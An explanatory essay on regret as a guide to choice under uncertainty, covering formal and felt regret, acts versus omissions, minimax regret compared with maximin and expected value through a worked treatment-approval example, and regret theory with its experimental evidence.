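# Regret as a guide to action: is it better to regret acting or failing to act?

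## What regret is, and what counts as failing to act

Regret is the painful thought that things would have gone better if one had chosen differently. In decision theory, the study of how to choose when results are uncertain, regret also means the gap between the result a person gets and the best result they could have had. Both senses matter when someone must choose without knowing how the choice will turn out. They can act and later wish they had not, or hold back and later wish they had acted. People disagree about whether one of these regrets is better to risk than the other, and whether the prospect of regret should influence the choice at all.

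A patient with an early-stage illness must decide whether to have surgery or wait. Surgery may stop the disease, but it may also cause lasting side effects. Waiting avoids those side effects but gives the disease time to progress. A committee deciding whether to approve a new treatment faces the same kind of choice, though other people will bear most of the consequences. So does a company deciding whether to release a powerful AI system it has built. Release could bring large benefits or serious harm to a great many people who had no part in the decision.

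Knowing that each option has advantages does little to settle the choice. Manski (2026), in *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined*, makes this point about choosing between monitoring a patient and treating aggressively. The better option depends on how large the health effects of the illness are relative to the side effects of treatment, so the comparison needs numbers.

### The treatment table

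Suppose the committee's new treatment is either safe or harmful, and the committee cannot tell which. Each possibility is a state of the world, one complete way the unknown facts might turn out. Approving the treatment gives +100 if it is safe and −60 if it is harmful, measured in some unit of benefit to patients, such as years of healthy life. Withholding it gives 0 in both states, because patients carry on as before.

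The regret of an option in a given state is the best result available in that state minus the option's result. If the treatment is safe, the best result is 100, so approving has a regret of 100 − 100 = 0 and withholding has a regret of 100 − 0 = 100. If it is harmful, the best result is 0, so withholding has a regret of 0 − 0 = 0 and approving has a regret of 0 − (−60) = 60.

| | Treatment is safe | Treatment is harmful |
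|---|---|---|
| Result of approving | +100 | −60 |
| Result of withholding | 0 | 0 |
| Regret of approving | 0 | 60 |
| Regret of withholding | 100 | 0 |

The committee can therefore err by approving a harmful treatment, for a loss of 60, or by withholding a safe one, for a loss of 100. Neither option is best in both states, so, as Manski puts it, a decision maker who does not know the state cannot choose the option with the best result.

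This quantity is formal regret, which some writers call opportunity loss. The statistician Leonard Savage defined it in *Foundations of Statistics* (1972), and one of his examples shows that an option can carry regret even when its result is fixed. In the example, a person may take or decline an even-money bet. Declining brings in nothing whatever happens, but if the event occurs, the person who declined has missed a gain of 1 and so has a formal regret of 1. Similarly, withholding the treatment always gives a result of 0, yet it has the largest regret in the table.

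Formal regret also leaves out whatever the choice cannot affect. In another of Savage's examples, a player guesses at hidden coins and, whatever the guess, pays a tax or collects a bonus that depends on the coins. The tax and the bonus change how well off the player ends up, but not the regret. If an epidemic left patients in the harmful state 40 units worse off under either decision, the results in that column would fall to −100 and −40, but the regrets would stay at 60 and 0.

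### The number and the feeling

Savage avoided the word "regret" for this quantity because he thought it "charged with emotion" and worried that readers would assume the person always finds out about the loss. The second worry matters a lot when comparing acting with failing to act. If the committee approves a harmful treatment, patients fall ill and people ask why, but if it withholds a safe one, nobody may ever learn that it would have worked. The committee then has a formal regret of 100 but no reason to feel regret.

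Felt regret is an emotion, the painful thought that a different choice would have gone better. It can be missing when formal regret is large, as in the withheld treatment, or present when formal regret is zero, if someone wrongly believes that the other option would have been better. When people do see how much better they could have done, the size of the difference seems to matter. *On bad decisions and disconfirmed expectancies* (Zeelenberg, van Dijk and colleagues, 2000) describes an experiment in which players offered a share of a sum of money to someone they took to be another player, then learned how much less they could have offered and still had a deal. Players who had overpaid by 10 guilders felt more regret than those who had overpaid by 2, and they offered less in a second round. Once the researchers adjusted for reported regret, the difference in second offers disappeared.

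Anticipated regret is felt regret that a person foresees before choosing, as when a smoker who has resolved to stop expects to feel bad about the next cigarette and so doesn't smoke it. Of the three kinds of regret, only anticipated regret and formal regret can guide the choice they concern. Felt regret comes after the choice that caused it, though it may well affect the next one.

None of the three proves that a decision was bad. Suppose good evidence gives the treatment a 90% chance of being safe. The expected value of approving, which is the average of the possible results weighted by their probabilities, is 0.9 × 100 − 0.1 × 60 = 84, against 0 for withholding, so by that standard the committee should approve. There is still a 10% chance that the treatment will turn out to be harmful. If it does, the committee will have a formal regret of 60 and probably a painful few months, even though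 it made the better choice given what it knew.

### Disappointment and guilt

Zeelenberg and colleagues distinguish regret, which people feel when a rejected option would have been better, from disappointment, which they feel when an outcome is worse than expected. A person can feel one without the other. A committee that withholds the treatment and gets the result it expected has no cause for disappointment, but it may regret the decision if another country approves the treatment and patients there recover. A patient who takes the only treatment there is and recovers less than hoped may be disappointed, but has no better option to regret rejecting.

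Regret and disappointment also differ in their link to responsibility. In studies that these psychologists review, participants attributed more regret to people whose own choice led to a poor outcome, and more disappointment to people whose poor outcome came from a random procedure. In a further study, participants recalled an episode of either regret or disappointment. Those recalling regret reported a stronger urge to correct the mistake (6.80 against 4.89 on a nine-point scale), and those recalling disappointment reported feeling more powerless (7.08 against 5.84).

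Guilt is closer to regret, since both involve feeling responsible. Zeelenberg and Breugelmans (2008), in *The Role of Interpersonal Harm in Distinguishing Regret From Guilt*, asked 50 people on a university campus to imagine leaving their shoes on the bathroom floor at night. In one version they trip over the shoes and break a foot, and in the other their mother does. Guilt was clearly higher when the mother got hurt (7.76 against 5.32 on a scale from 0 to 10), while regret hardly differed (7.16 against 6.28, a difference that could be due to chance). The sample is small and the feelings are imagined, but two further studies had similar results. If the pattern holds, the patient deciding about surgery risks mainly regret, whereas the committee and the AI developer also risk guilt, and what they call fear of regret may partly be a reluctance to hurt someone.

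### Does regret require a mistake?

Philosophers disagree about how much the concept of regret covers. On a narrow view, regret is a painful kind of self-reproach for having made a mistake. This is roughly the position of Paddy McQueen's book *Regret* (2024), as Lewis (2025) summarises it in a review. Bernard Williams proposed a much broader view, that the thought at the heart of regret is "how much better if it had been otherwise". This gives regret a very wide range of objects, as Scarre (2017) observes in *The 'constitutive thought' of regret*, so that one could even regret the weather.

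Richardson (2025), in *An encompassing account of regret*, defines regret as a feeling of discomfort that arises when things are, or will be, worse in terms of something one values than they might have been. She corrects Williams on one point, arguing that a thought is not enough for regret, because a person can truthfully say they regret something, meaning that they judge it regrettable, and feel nothing. She otherwise defends a wide view, on which regret need not concern the past or one's own conduct. For example, someone can regret now that they will never see an offender face justice, which differs from predicting a feeling they will have later.

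Her case against the mistake requirement bears most directly on choice under uncertainty. She uses Williams's example of a lorry driver who drives with perfect care but hits a child. The driver made no error and does not think he did, but most people would expect him to feel regret and would think it appropriate. She also points to people who knowingly choose the lesser of two evils. They may regret their choice even though they believe it was correct, because what they chose was still an evil.

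The philosopher Daniel Jacobson has replied to examples like the lorry driver's. He argues that the function of regret is to make people change their policies, and that a careful driver has no policy to change. Richardson doubts that regret has one defining function. She notes that people often feel terrible and change nothing, and that even after a real mistake there is sometimes no policy to change. Jacobson also objects that, on the wide view, a present-day historian would be as entitled as Neville Chamberlain to regret the Munich agreement of 1938. Richardson answers that regret fits only those who care about something the event affected, and that only Chamberlain could regret having played the part he did.

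The lesser-evil case looks like the harder one for the narrow view, since it involves a deliberate choice and no bad luck. If it is a valid counterexample, avoiding regret and avoiding mistakes are different aims, because a committee could decide flawlessly and still have something to regret. There is less need to take sides on how broad the concept of regret is. A person choosing between acting and holding back is concerned with regret over that choice, and *Reasons for Regret* offers the formula "how much better if I had done otherwise", which fits this concern better than Williams's formula does. It also covers the lorry driver, because it requires only that the action was his.

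### Acts, omissions and defaults

"Doing otherwise" can mean acting instead of holding back, or holding back instead of acting. Telling these apart requires knowing the default, which is what will happen if the person does not intervene. An act changes the default, while an omission leaves it in place when the person could have changed it.

Whether declining surgery is an act or an omission can depend on how a hospital schedules it. If a hospital books every patient for surgery, a patient who does not want it has to cancel, which is an act. If a hospital operates only on patients who ask, a patient who does not want surgery can say nothing, which is an omission. Suppose two such patients have the same illness and, without the operation, the same prospects. Their formal regret is the same because it depends only on results. Their feelings may differ, and so may the judgement of an onlooker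 who thinks people are more responsible for what they do than for what they let happen.

An omission in this sense can take a lot of work. If the rules keep treatments off the market until someone approves them, a committee that meets for six months, votes and publishes a forty-page refusal has left the default in place, so its refusal is an omission. If the rules let treatments be sold until someone bans them, the same committee would have to act to keep a treatment off the market. Somebody chose those rules, so one person's omission may depend on another person's earlier act.

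Statistical practice also has a default. When researchers test a new treatment against an existing one, they usually keep the existing one unless the data strongly contradict the hypothesis that the two perform equally. By convention, they hold the chance of wrongly rejecting that hypothesis to 5% but accept a 10–20% chance of missing a real difference. Manski objects that nothing in the theory of hypothesis testing justifies this asymmetry, and that the convention ignores how much patients lose from each error. In the treatment table, patients lose more when the new treatment is wrongly withheld than when it is wrongly given, yet the convention guards more tightly against wrongly giving it.

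### Risk and deep uncertainty

How the committee should use the table depends on whether it knows how likely each of the two states is. Decision theorists call the situation risk when the probabilities are known, and deep uncertainty, or ambiguity, when they are unknown or disputed. A hospital that has performed an operation ten thousand times can tell a patient the risk of complications. Climate science is closer to deep uncertainty. Manski notes that several dozen groups run their own climate models, and that there is no agreed way to pick the best one from the historical record.

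Under risk, if the treatment is safe with probability *p*, approving it has an expected value of 100*p* − 60(1 − *p*), or 160*p* − 60, which is above zero when *p* exceeds 0.375. The average regret is 60(1 − *p*) for approving and 100*p* for withholding, so approving also has the lower average regret exactly when *p* exceeds 0.375. A committee that trusts its probabilities and cares about averages will therefore make the same decision whether or not it uses formal regret.

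This agreement is not much help under deep uncertainty. If one expert puts *p* at 0.6 and another at 0.2, approving has an expected value of 36 or of −28, and the committee has no neutral way to choose between the two estimates. Bayesian decision theorists would have the committee settle on its own probability and proceed as before. Others doubt that such a number would be credible and look for rules that use only the table. Even those rules assume that the table lists every possibility. If the treatment is safe for adults but dangerous for children, and nobody has thought of that, the committee can't discover it by calculating with these two columns.

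Advisers who accept every number in the table can still disagree about what the committee should do. Some think that only results and their probabilities matter, and that regret should not count at all. Others give weight to the regret a person expects to feel, or follow minimax regret, the rule of choosing the option whose largest possible formal regret is smallest. Advisers can also disagree about whether acts and omissions count alike. Many people hold that causing a harm is worse than allowing an equal one, but critics attribute this view to omission bias, a tendency to favour inaction even when the results of acting are as good or better. The table also does not show whether a mistake is permanent. A committee that withholds the treatment this year can usually approve it next year, whereas it may be unable to reverse the injuries from a harmful treatment. But if the treatment was safe,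 the delay also does irreversible harm to patients who die during that year.

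## The view that one should keep the largest possible regret small

Supporters of minimax regret offer it as a rule for deep uncertainty, when a committee cannot say how likely each possible state of the world is. Under this rule, the committee considers how much patients would lose if each option turned out to be wrong, and chooses the option for which the largest such loss is smallest.

### Savage's alternative to maximin

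In 1950 the statistician Abraham Wald published a book on a general theory of statistical decisions that used maximin, the rule of picking the option whose worst result is least bad. Savage, reviewing the book a year later, called this rule "ultra-pessimistic" and complained that someone who followed it might ignore any amount of relevant evidence (reproduced in course material from cemmap, a London centre for econometrics). He proposed judging an option by how far it could fall short of the best one available. Dominitz and Manski describe this as an option's maximum distance from optimality in *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025).

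In symbols, let *w*(*c*, *s*) be the result of option *c* in state *s*. Minimax regret solves

min over *c* of max over *s* of [ max over *d* of *w*(*d*, *s*) − *w*(*c*, *s*) ].

The expression in square brackets is the formal regret of *c* in state *s*, where *d* is any available option. The committee finds each option's largest regret across the states, then picks the option whose largest regret is smallest.

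In the treatment table, the worst result is −60 for approving and 0 for withholding, so a committee that follows maximin withholds. The largest regret is 60 for approving and 100 for withholding, so a committee that follows minimax regret approves. A committee that maximises expected value must first estimate the probability of harm, and it approves if that estimate is below 62.5%.

According to Puppe and Schlag (2006), a central objection to maximin is that its choice depends only on the state with the lowest results, however low these are. Suppose there might be an epidemic in which patients would lose 500 units if the committee withholds the treatment and 499 if it approves it. Under maximin the committee now approves, because −499 is the better of the two worst results. This one-unit difference decides the matter, and the 60 units that patients could lose from a harmful treatment no longer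 count. The regrets in the epidemic are only 1 and 0, so under minimax regret the committee still approves, for the same reason as before.

Anderson and Zachary (2022), in *Minimax decision rules for planning under uncertainty*, give this kind of case as a reason to prefer minimax regret. They also compared it with the worst-cost rule on problems with three options and two equally likely scenarios, drawing each cost at random between 0 and 1. The average cost was slightly lower under minimax regret, at 0.329 compared with 0.343.

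Savage's more serious complaint is that maximin can lead a committee to ignore useful evidence. Suppose a trial passes 90% of safe treatments and 5% of harmful ones, and the committee considers approving whatever passes. If the treatment is harmful, this policy has an average result of −3 (a 5% chance of −60). Withholding guarantees 0, so a committee following maximin withholds without looking at the trial, however small the chance that a harmful treatment passes. Under minimax regret, the policy has an average regret of 10 if the treatment is safe (a 10% chance of losing 100) and 3 if it is harmful. Its largest regret is therefore 10, compared with 60 for always approving and 100 for always withholding, so the committee uses the trial.

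This problem also arises beyond the example. *Decision Theory for Treatment Choice Problems with Partial Identification* (2023) proves that, for a class of problems in which the data leave the better treatment uncertain, maximin preserves the status quo whatever the data show. Che, Li and Luo (2026), in *Learning Against Nature*, adopt minimax regret for a similar reason. They model a person learning from data of unknown quality. Under maximin, that person would assume the data were worthless and ignore them.

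As Manski explains, regret in a choice between two treatments is the probability of a mistake multiplied by the loss it causes. Conventional error rates allow a 5% chance of wrongly adopting a new treatment and up to a 20% chance of wrongly rejecting one, which in the trial example would give regrets of 3 and 20. A committee following minimax regret would therefore want a more lenient test, accepting more wrong approvals in return for fewer wrong refusals.

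### Manski's case for the rule

Manski recommends minimax regret, among other rules, to planners who do not find it credible to put a probability distribution on the possible states. The recommendation is part of his long-running criticism of what he calls incredible certitude, the habit of reporting exact predictions that rest on assumptions nobody can support. He worries that the Bayesian approach makes planners look better informed than they are when their probabilities are guesses based on little evidence. Minimax regret lets planners consider every possibility they have no good reason to exclude.

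Manski, Sanstad and DeCanio applied this idea to climate policy. Climate researchers often average the forecasts of rival models into a single projection. The three instead assumed that any of six prominent models could be correct, and looked for the policy whose largest possible regret across the six was smallest.

When neither option is at least as good as the other in every state, he thinks a choice can be reasonable but not optimal. He considers minimax regret reasonable because it limits how far the planner's choice can fall short of the best one. One might ask why a planner should care about that shortfall, since patients experience results and not regrets. Opocher (2026), in *Producing Policy Recommendations*, suggests imagining that a policymaker must compensate people for every wrong decision. The largest regret is then the most the policymaker could owe, which in the treatment table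 is 60 for approving and 100 for withholding. Opocher concedes that nobody may ever pay this compensation, for example because nobody can identify the mistake.

Planners also have practical reasons for liking the rule. Anderson and Zachary note that it has become popular as "least worst regret" and has been proposed for flood defence, waste management and the siting of facilities. A public body's decision about infrastructure can determine whether a firm succeeds or fails, so officials may be suspected of adjusting probabilities to get the result they want. A fixed procedure that needs no probabilities protects them from that suspicion.

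### No special place for the default

The formula does not depend on which option is the default. Suppose the treatment is already on sale, and the committee must decide whether to ban it. Leaving it on sale is now an omission and keeping it from patients is an act, but the results are the same as before. The largest regrets are still 60 for leaving it on sale and 100 for banning it, so the committee leaves it on sale. By following the same rule, the committee acts in one case and refrains from acting in the other, and in both it avoids the mistake that could lead to the larger loss. If a harmful treatment would do patients 160 units of harm instead of 60, the committee would keep it from them, either by refusing approval or by banning it.

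Minimax regret does not tend to favour inaction, because it counts a missed benefit as a loss in the same way as a harm. Maximin, another rule about worst cases, often does favour inaction, because the result of the status quo tends to be known, while a change could make things worse. Someone who thinks that causing harm is worse than allowing it could still use minimax regret, but would have to adjust the results first. For instance, if the committee counted harm from its own approval double, the regret of approving would rise to 120 and it would withhold approval.

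### Treating some of the patients

So far the committee has had to treat everyone or no one. If it can instead treat a share *f* of otherwise similar patients, the calculation changes. When the treatment is safe, the untreated patients miss out, and the regret is 100(1 − *f*). When it is harmful, the treated patients suffer, and the regret is 60*f*. Raising *f* reduces the first amount and increases the second, so the larger of the two is smallest when they are equal:

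100(1 − *f*) = 60*f*, which gives *f* = 100/160 = 62.5%.

The regret is then 37.5 in either state, well below the 60 that the committee risks by treating everyone. *Identification and Statistical Decision Theory* (2022) gives the general formula. If the largest regrets of two options are *A* and *B*, dividing the choice reduces the largest regret to *AB*/(*A* + *B*), here 6,000/160. This is smaller than both *A* and *B*, so under this rule dividing is always better than choosing one option when it is uncertain which is better. Under maximin the committee would still treat nobody, since treating even a few patients makes the worst result negative.

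Manski argues for diversification because it balances two kinds of error. Treating everyone rules out wrongly withholding a good treatment but exposes the whole population to a treatment that may be harmful, and treating no one does the reverse. If the committee divides the patients, it will certainly make a mistake with some of them, but neither mistake can be as large. He compares this to not putting all one's eggs in one basket. The argument doesn't depend on learning anything from the treated patients, although a committee might well want to do that too.

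The figure of 62.5% is both the share to treat and the probability of harm above which a committee maximising expected value would withhold the treatment. Both come from the same equation, which balances a loss of 100 against a loss of 60, but the two rules lead to different decisions. A committee that trusts a 50% probability of harm and maximises expected value would treat everyone, because that has an expected value of 20, compared with 12.5 for treating 62.5% of patients. Dividing patients never maximises expected value except in an exact tie. Diversification works like insurance against being badly wrong, and in this example it lowers expected value by 7.5 units.

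It may also be unavailable. *Econometrics For Decision Making* (2019) points out that laws, or norms calling for "equal treatment of equals", can require a planner to give everyone the same treatment. A lottery would give every patient an equal chance, which may satisfy some people who object to the unequal result. Tossing a weighted coin to decide whether to approve for everyone or withhold from everyone is less convincing. The average regret would be 37.5 in each state, but patients would bear the full 60 or 100 if the toss led to the wrong decision.

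Splitting patients between treatments has some support beyond the basic rule. *Treatment Choice with Nonlinear Regret* (2022) finds it optimal when trial data are available and the planner minimises the largest average squared regret, which penalises large mistakes more than in proportion to their size.

### A planner at the midpoint

Minimax regret uses no probabilities, but with two options it can lead to the same choices as acting on a particular guess. Manski (2024), in *Using Ordinal Voting to Compare the Utilitarian Welfare of a Status Quo*, shows this for a government that is considering a new policy. The government knows average welfare under the status quo, on a scale from 0 to 1, and holds a vote in which all citizens choose whichever policy is better for them. The vote reveals how many people would gain, but not how much. This limits average welfare under the new policy to a range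 that always includes the status quo value, so the government can't tell which policy is better.

Under maximin, the government keeps the status quo whatever the vote. Under minimax regret, it adopts the new policy if the midpoint of the range is above status quo welfare, which happens when the share voting for change exceeds that welfare. Suppose status quo welfare is 0.7 and 60% vote for change. The midpoint is halfway between these figures, at 0.65, so the government keeps the status quo even though a majority voted against it. If welfare were 0.3 and only 40% voted for change, the midpoint would be 0.35 and the government would adopt the new policy. A Bayesian planner whose best estimate was the midpoint would make the same decision in each case.

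The same reasoning applies to any choice between an option whose value is known and one whose value could fall anywhere in a range. The regret of keeping the known option is largest when the alternative is at the top of its range, and the regret of switching is largest when the alternative is at the bottom. Switching therefore has the smaller maximum regret exactly when the top is further from the known value than the bottom is, which means that the midpoint of the range is above the known value. In the treatment table, approving could be worth anything from −60 to +100, with a midpoint of +20. This is above 0, the value of not approving, so the committee approves, as it would if it thought the treatment equally likely to be safe or harmful.

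A sceptic could fairly say that the rule implicitly treats the probability of harm as one half. If an expert has good evidence that harm is 90% likely, the committee should use that evidence, and approving on the basis of the rule would be a mistake. Without such evidence, it seems reassuring that the rule leads to the same choice as a planner would make with a probability of one half, since the rule is then not especially pessimistic. But this match can fail as soon as there is a third option.

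### How an unchosen option can change the decision

Suppose a company offers the committee a rival treatment, which gives −50 if the first treatment is safe and +90 if the first is harmful. The committee must choose a single option for all the patients.

| | First treatment is safe | First treatment is harmful | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approving the first | +100 (regret 0) | −60 (regret 150) | 150 |
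| Withholding both | 0 (regret 100) | 0 (regret 90) | 100 |
| Approving the rival | −50 (regret 150) | +90 (regret 0) | 150 |

Withholding now has the smallest maximum regret, so the committee withholds. Before the offer, it would have approved the first treatment. A rival that the committee does not choose has changed its decision, even though the results of approving the first treatment and of withholding are the same as before. The rival raises the best available result in the harmful state from 0 to 90, which increases the regret of approving the first treatment from 60 to 150.

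This violates the independence of irrelevant alternatives, the axiom that adding an option should not change a choice unless the new option is the one chosen. The mathematician John Milnor's *Games Against Nature* (1951, published in a book in 1954) was an early study of decision rules in terms of such axioms. Also in 1954, the statistician Herman Chernoff used the axiom to argue against minimax regret.

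The example looks even worse when the committee compares the options in pairs. Withholding loses to the first treatment, because its largest regret is 100 and the treatment's is 60. It also loses to the rival, because its largest regret is then 90 and the rival's is 50. Yet withholding wins when all three options are available. It also never has the highest expected value, whatever the probability of harm. The first treatment has a positive expected value whenever that probability is below 62.5%, and the rival has one whenever it is above about 36%, so at least one of them always has a higher expected value than withholding, whose expected value is 0.

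Results like these mean that no single ranking of options can represent the rule. *Choice Structures in Games* (2023) gives an example in which a player is indifferent among three of her four actions. When one of the three becomes unavailable, she is no longer indifferent between the other two. Anderson and Zachary find that such failures are widespread, and warn that competing firms could exploit them when a planner chooses among their projects. To keep the first treatment off the market, a competitor could submit the rival without expecting its approval.

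Defenders reply that the rival is relevant. Once it is available, a committee that approved the first treatment has passed up a gain of 90 if that treatment turns out to be harmful, and a rule about missed opportunities ought to respond to a new opportunity. They therefore replace the axiom with a weaker one, which *Dynamically Consistent Statistical Decisions* (2026) calls independence of never strictly optimal alternatives. Under the weaker axiom, adding an option must not change the choice among the old ones if, in every state, some old option is at least as good as the new one. The rival is strictly best when the first treatment is harmful, so the axiom allows it to change the decision. Anderson and Zachary report that the economist Jörg Stoye has given eight axioms, including this one, that together imply minimax regret.

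The weaker axiom does rule out some suspicious behaviour, such as what marketing researchers call the decoy effect, in which adding a plainly inferior product makes a similar but better one more attractive. *Maximin Safety* (2015) shows that minimax regret can never produce this effect. If the company offered an inferior copy of the first treatment, worth 80 if safe and −80 if harmful, the best results would still be 100 if safe and 0 if harmful, so the regret of each existing option would not change.

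Manski gives a more radical reply, arguing that a rule should be judged by how well it serves a person in the choice they actually face, not by its consistency across choices they might have faced. He counts as rational any rule that never selects a dominated option, meaning one for which some other option does at least as well in every state and better in at least one. On this view, a committee choosing among three options need not worry about what it would have chosen if there had been only two.

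This answers the charge of inconsistency better than the worry about gaming, because a company that submits a proposal to change the outcome is affecting the choice the committee actually faces. The example also assumes that the committee must make a single choice for all its patients. If it can instead give half of them each treatment, the result is +25 if the first treatment is safe and +15 if it is harmful, which is better than withholding in both states. Minimax regret then leads to this even split, with a largest regret of 75, and no longer to the strangest result in the example, that the committee leaves everyone untreated.

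### Which states go on the list

Minimax regret also depends on which states the committee thinks to include. Suppose one member points out that the treatment could cause severe harm, with a result of −150. The largest regret of approving is then 150, so the committee withholds. If another member suggests that the treatment might work unexpectedly well, with a result of +300, the largest regret of withholding rises to 300 and the committee approves again. Each member has to show only that the new state should be included, not that it is likely.

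Anderson and Zachary conclude that the rule often replaces arbitrary probabilities with an equally arbitrary choice of a few scenarios. They show that, under standard conditions, when choices can vary continuously, the number of scenarios that determine the answer is at most one more than the number of quantities the planner controls. If a committee deciding only what share of patients to treat listed fifty scenarios, at most two would determine the answer. Opocher adds that the worst cases in theoretical work are often implausible. He suggests updating the worst case once data arrive, so that it covers only the possibilities that remain.

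Dominitz and Manski have acknowledged the difficulty. They originally advised a decision maker to use a realistic list, one that neither leaves out real possibilities nor ignores good information, but later judged this advice too loose to act on. In *Decision Theory with Degree of Membership in the State Space*, Dominitz and Manski (2026) propose giving each state a degree of membership between 0 and 1, rather than simply including or excluding it. The committee multiplies each regret by the membership of its state, then finds the largest weighted regret for each option. If severe harm has a membership of 0.5 and the two original states have 1, the largest weighted regret is 75 for approving and 100 for withholding, so the committee approves. If severe harm has a membership above two thirds, the committee withholds.

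Degrees of membership, unlike probabilities, need not add up to 1, so the committee can raise the membership of one state without lowering any other. An earlier proposal, *Weighted Sets of Probabilities and Minimax Weighted Expected Regret* (2013), put weights on whole probability distributions instead of on states. Weighting works less well with maximin. If every result is positive, multiplying by a membership of 0 makes the results in an impossible state the lowest of all, so that state determines the choice.

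Dominitz and Manski also add a residual state, which covers whatever nobody has thought of. The committee can't know the results there, but it may be willing to set limits on them. Suppose it thinks that in this state approving could be up to 1,000 units worse than withholding, and could not be better. If the residual state has a membership above 0.1, the weighted regret of approving exceeds 100 and the committee withholds. This is a version of the precautionary principle, the idea that one should prefer safe options to those that might bring nasty surprises. It relies on the assumption that surprises will be bad. If unforeseen benefits could be just as large, withholding would have the same weighted regret in the residual state, and the two options would tie.

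It remains unclear where the degrees of membership should come from. Dominitz and Manski plan to ask real decision makers for them and see how people use them. Some may in effect give probabilities. In the original treatment table, the committee approves under the weighted rule when the safe state's degree of membership is more than 60% of the harmful state's. Someone who treated these degrees as odds and maximised expected value would approve in the same cases.

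## The view that regret may be weighed alongside outcomes

Minimax regret makes a decision depend entirely on the largest possible regret and leaves probabilities out. According to regret theory, which economists developed in the early 1980s, people care about results and how likely they are, but also about how each result compares with what they would have had from the option they turned down. Graham Loomes and Robert Sugden published one version in 1982, and David Bell published another the same year in *Regret in Decision Making under Uncertainty*.

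Both were alternatives to expected utility theory, the standard account of rational choice, in which a person maximises expected value. Bell suggested that the standard theory may only appear to fail, because it describes the result of a gamble by money alone. Someone who declines a bet and then sees it pay out has as much money as someone who never had the chance to bet, but may also feel regret. People who want to avoid that feeling may accept a lower average return.

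### Comparing options state by state

Suppose a person chooses option A and rejects option B. In each state *s*, they get the result *w*(A, *s*), and they also feel regret if B would have been better. If A turns out better, they may be glad of it, which Loomes and Sugden call rejoicing. Adding these feelings to the results of both options and comparing the totals gives a simple rule. The person prefers A to B when

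Σ over *s* of *p*(*s*) × *Q*[*w*(A, *s*) − *w*(B, *s*)] > 0.

Here *p*(*s*) is the probability of the state, and *Q* gives the weight of a difference of a given size. A difference counts equally whichever option it favours, so *Q*(−*d*) = −*Q*(*d*). If *Q*(*d*) = *d*, the person would maximise expected value. Regret theorists usually assume that large differences get extra weight, so that a difference of 2 counts more than twice as much as a difference of 1.

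Suppose, for example, that there is no rejoicing and the pain of regret equals the square of the shortfall. Then *Q*(*d*) = *d* + *d*² when *d* is positive. In the treatment table, approving is better by 1 (in hundreds of units) if the treatment is safe and worse by 0.6 if it is harmful. With regret included, these differences become 2 and 0.96, so the committee approves when the probability of safety is above about 0.32, compared with 0.375 without regret. Regret makes this committee slightly more willing to approve because missing a safe treatment is the larger of its two possible losses.

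### The choices it was meant to explain

In 1979 the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky reported that most people prefer a certain 3,000 to an 80% chance of 4,000, but most prefer a 20% chance of 4,000 to a 25% chance of 3,000. The chances in the second pair are a quarter of those in the first, and under expected utility theory, dividing both chances by the same number should not change which option a person prefers. This switch in preference is known as the common ratio effect.

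Regret theory can account for it. If we use the same *Q* as before and measure amounts in thousands, a difference of 1 counts as 2, 3 as 12 and 4 as 20. Someone who gives up the certain 3,000 has an 80% chance of being 1 better off and a 20% chance of being 3 worse off. The weighted advantage is 0.8 × 2 = 1.6 and the disadvantage is 0.2 × 12 = 2.4, so they keep the 3,000.

With the smaller chances, the answer depends on whether the two gambles use separate draws or share one draw, in which the 4,000 option pays only when the 3,000 option would have paid too.

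| | Separate draws | One shared draw |
|---|---|---|
| Both options pay | 5% | 20% |
| Only the 4,000 option pays | 15% | 0% |
| Only the 3,000 option pays | 20% | 5% |
| Neither pays | 60% | 75% |

With separate draws, the 4,000 option has a weighted advantage of 0.05 × 2 + 0.15 × 20 = 3.1, against 0.2 × 12 = 2.4 for the 3,000 option, so the person now takes the riskier gamble, as most people did. With a shared draw, the weighted advantage is 0.4 for the 4,000 option and 0.6 for the 3,000 option, so the person goes back to the 3,000 option. Each gamble has the same prizes and chances either way, so under expected utility theory how the draws are arranged should not matter, but it changes what the person could regret.

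Regret theorists also wanted to explain the Allais paradox, in which people reverse their preference between two gambles when the gambles' common part changes.

### Preferences that go round in a circle

Because the theory compares options in pairs, it can produce preferences that no ranking could represent. Suppose there are three equally likely states and three options with these results:

| | State 1 | State 2 | State 3 |
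|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| B | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| C | 3 | 1 | 2 |

Option A is worse than B by 1 in two states and better by 2 in the third. If a difference of 2 counts for more than two differences of 1, the person prefers A to B. B compares with C in the same way, and C with A, so the person also prefers B to C and C to A.

The same argument applies to any three results rotated across the states in the same way. If the gap between the lowest and the middle is *a*, and the gap between the middle and the highest is *b*, each pairwise preference depends on how *Q*(*a* + *b*) compares with *Q*(*a*) + *Q*(*b*). If these differ, the preferences form a cycle. They are equal for every pair of gaps only when *Q* is proportional to the difference between results, in which case the person is maximising expected value. So anyone whose *Q* is not proportional to the difference will have cyclic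 preferences over some set of options.

A cycle violates transitivity, the requirement that someone who prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C. Some people defend transitivity as a matter of logic. The economist Steven Humphrey notes that others rely on the more controversial argument that anyone who violates it could become a money pump. Suppose the person in the example holds A. They would pay a little to exchange A for C, then C for B, then B for A. They would then have A again but less money, and a trader could repeat the process until they had none.

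Regret theorists reply that preferences between pairs of options need not be transitive, because what a person gets from an option depends partly on what they reject. Someone who takes A over B can end up at most 1 worse off than if they had taken B, while someone who takes A over C could end up 2 worse off than if they had taken C. Taking A is a different experience in the two cases, so a person can want it in one and not the other without contradiction.

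This answers the appeal to logic better than it answers the argument about the trader. In *Some implications of a more general form of regret theory*, Loomes and Sugden responded to the money pump by extending the theory to choices among more than two options. They showed that, under the extended theory, a person with cyclic pairwise preferences does not keep exchanging for ever and cannot go bankrupt in this way. The example suggests that this is because each of the three options is best in one state, second best in another and worst in the third, so a person who compares every option with both of the others has no reason to favour any of them or to pay for an exchange. This seems to require considering all three options together, though. Someone who treated each offer as a fresh choice between two options could still lose money to the trader.

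### Evidence from experiments

Regret theory predicts that people's choices between two gambles depend on how the gambles' results line up across states of the world, even when each gamble's payoffs and probabilities stay the same. Starmer and Sugden (1989) tested this with common ratio problems, some with real gains and some with real losses. Changing the alignment systematically shifted choices in the direction the theory predicts.

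Later work offered a less interesting explanation for this result. People seem to give a prize more weight when it appears under two separate states than when it appears under one state with the same total probability, which is called an event-splitting effect. In the table of draws above, the 4,000 prize appears in one row when the draw is shared and in two rows when the draws are separate, so separating the draws could make the 4,000 option more attractive even to someone who never thinks about regret. *Testing for juxtaposition and event splitting effects* (1993) describes an experiment that tested for the two effects independently, and attributes the earlier results largely to event splitting. *Regret Aversion or Event-Splitting Effects?* (1995) reports the same conclusion from a further experiment, whether participants had complete or incomplete information.

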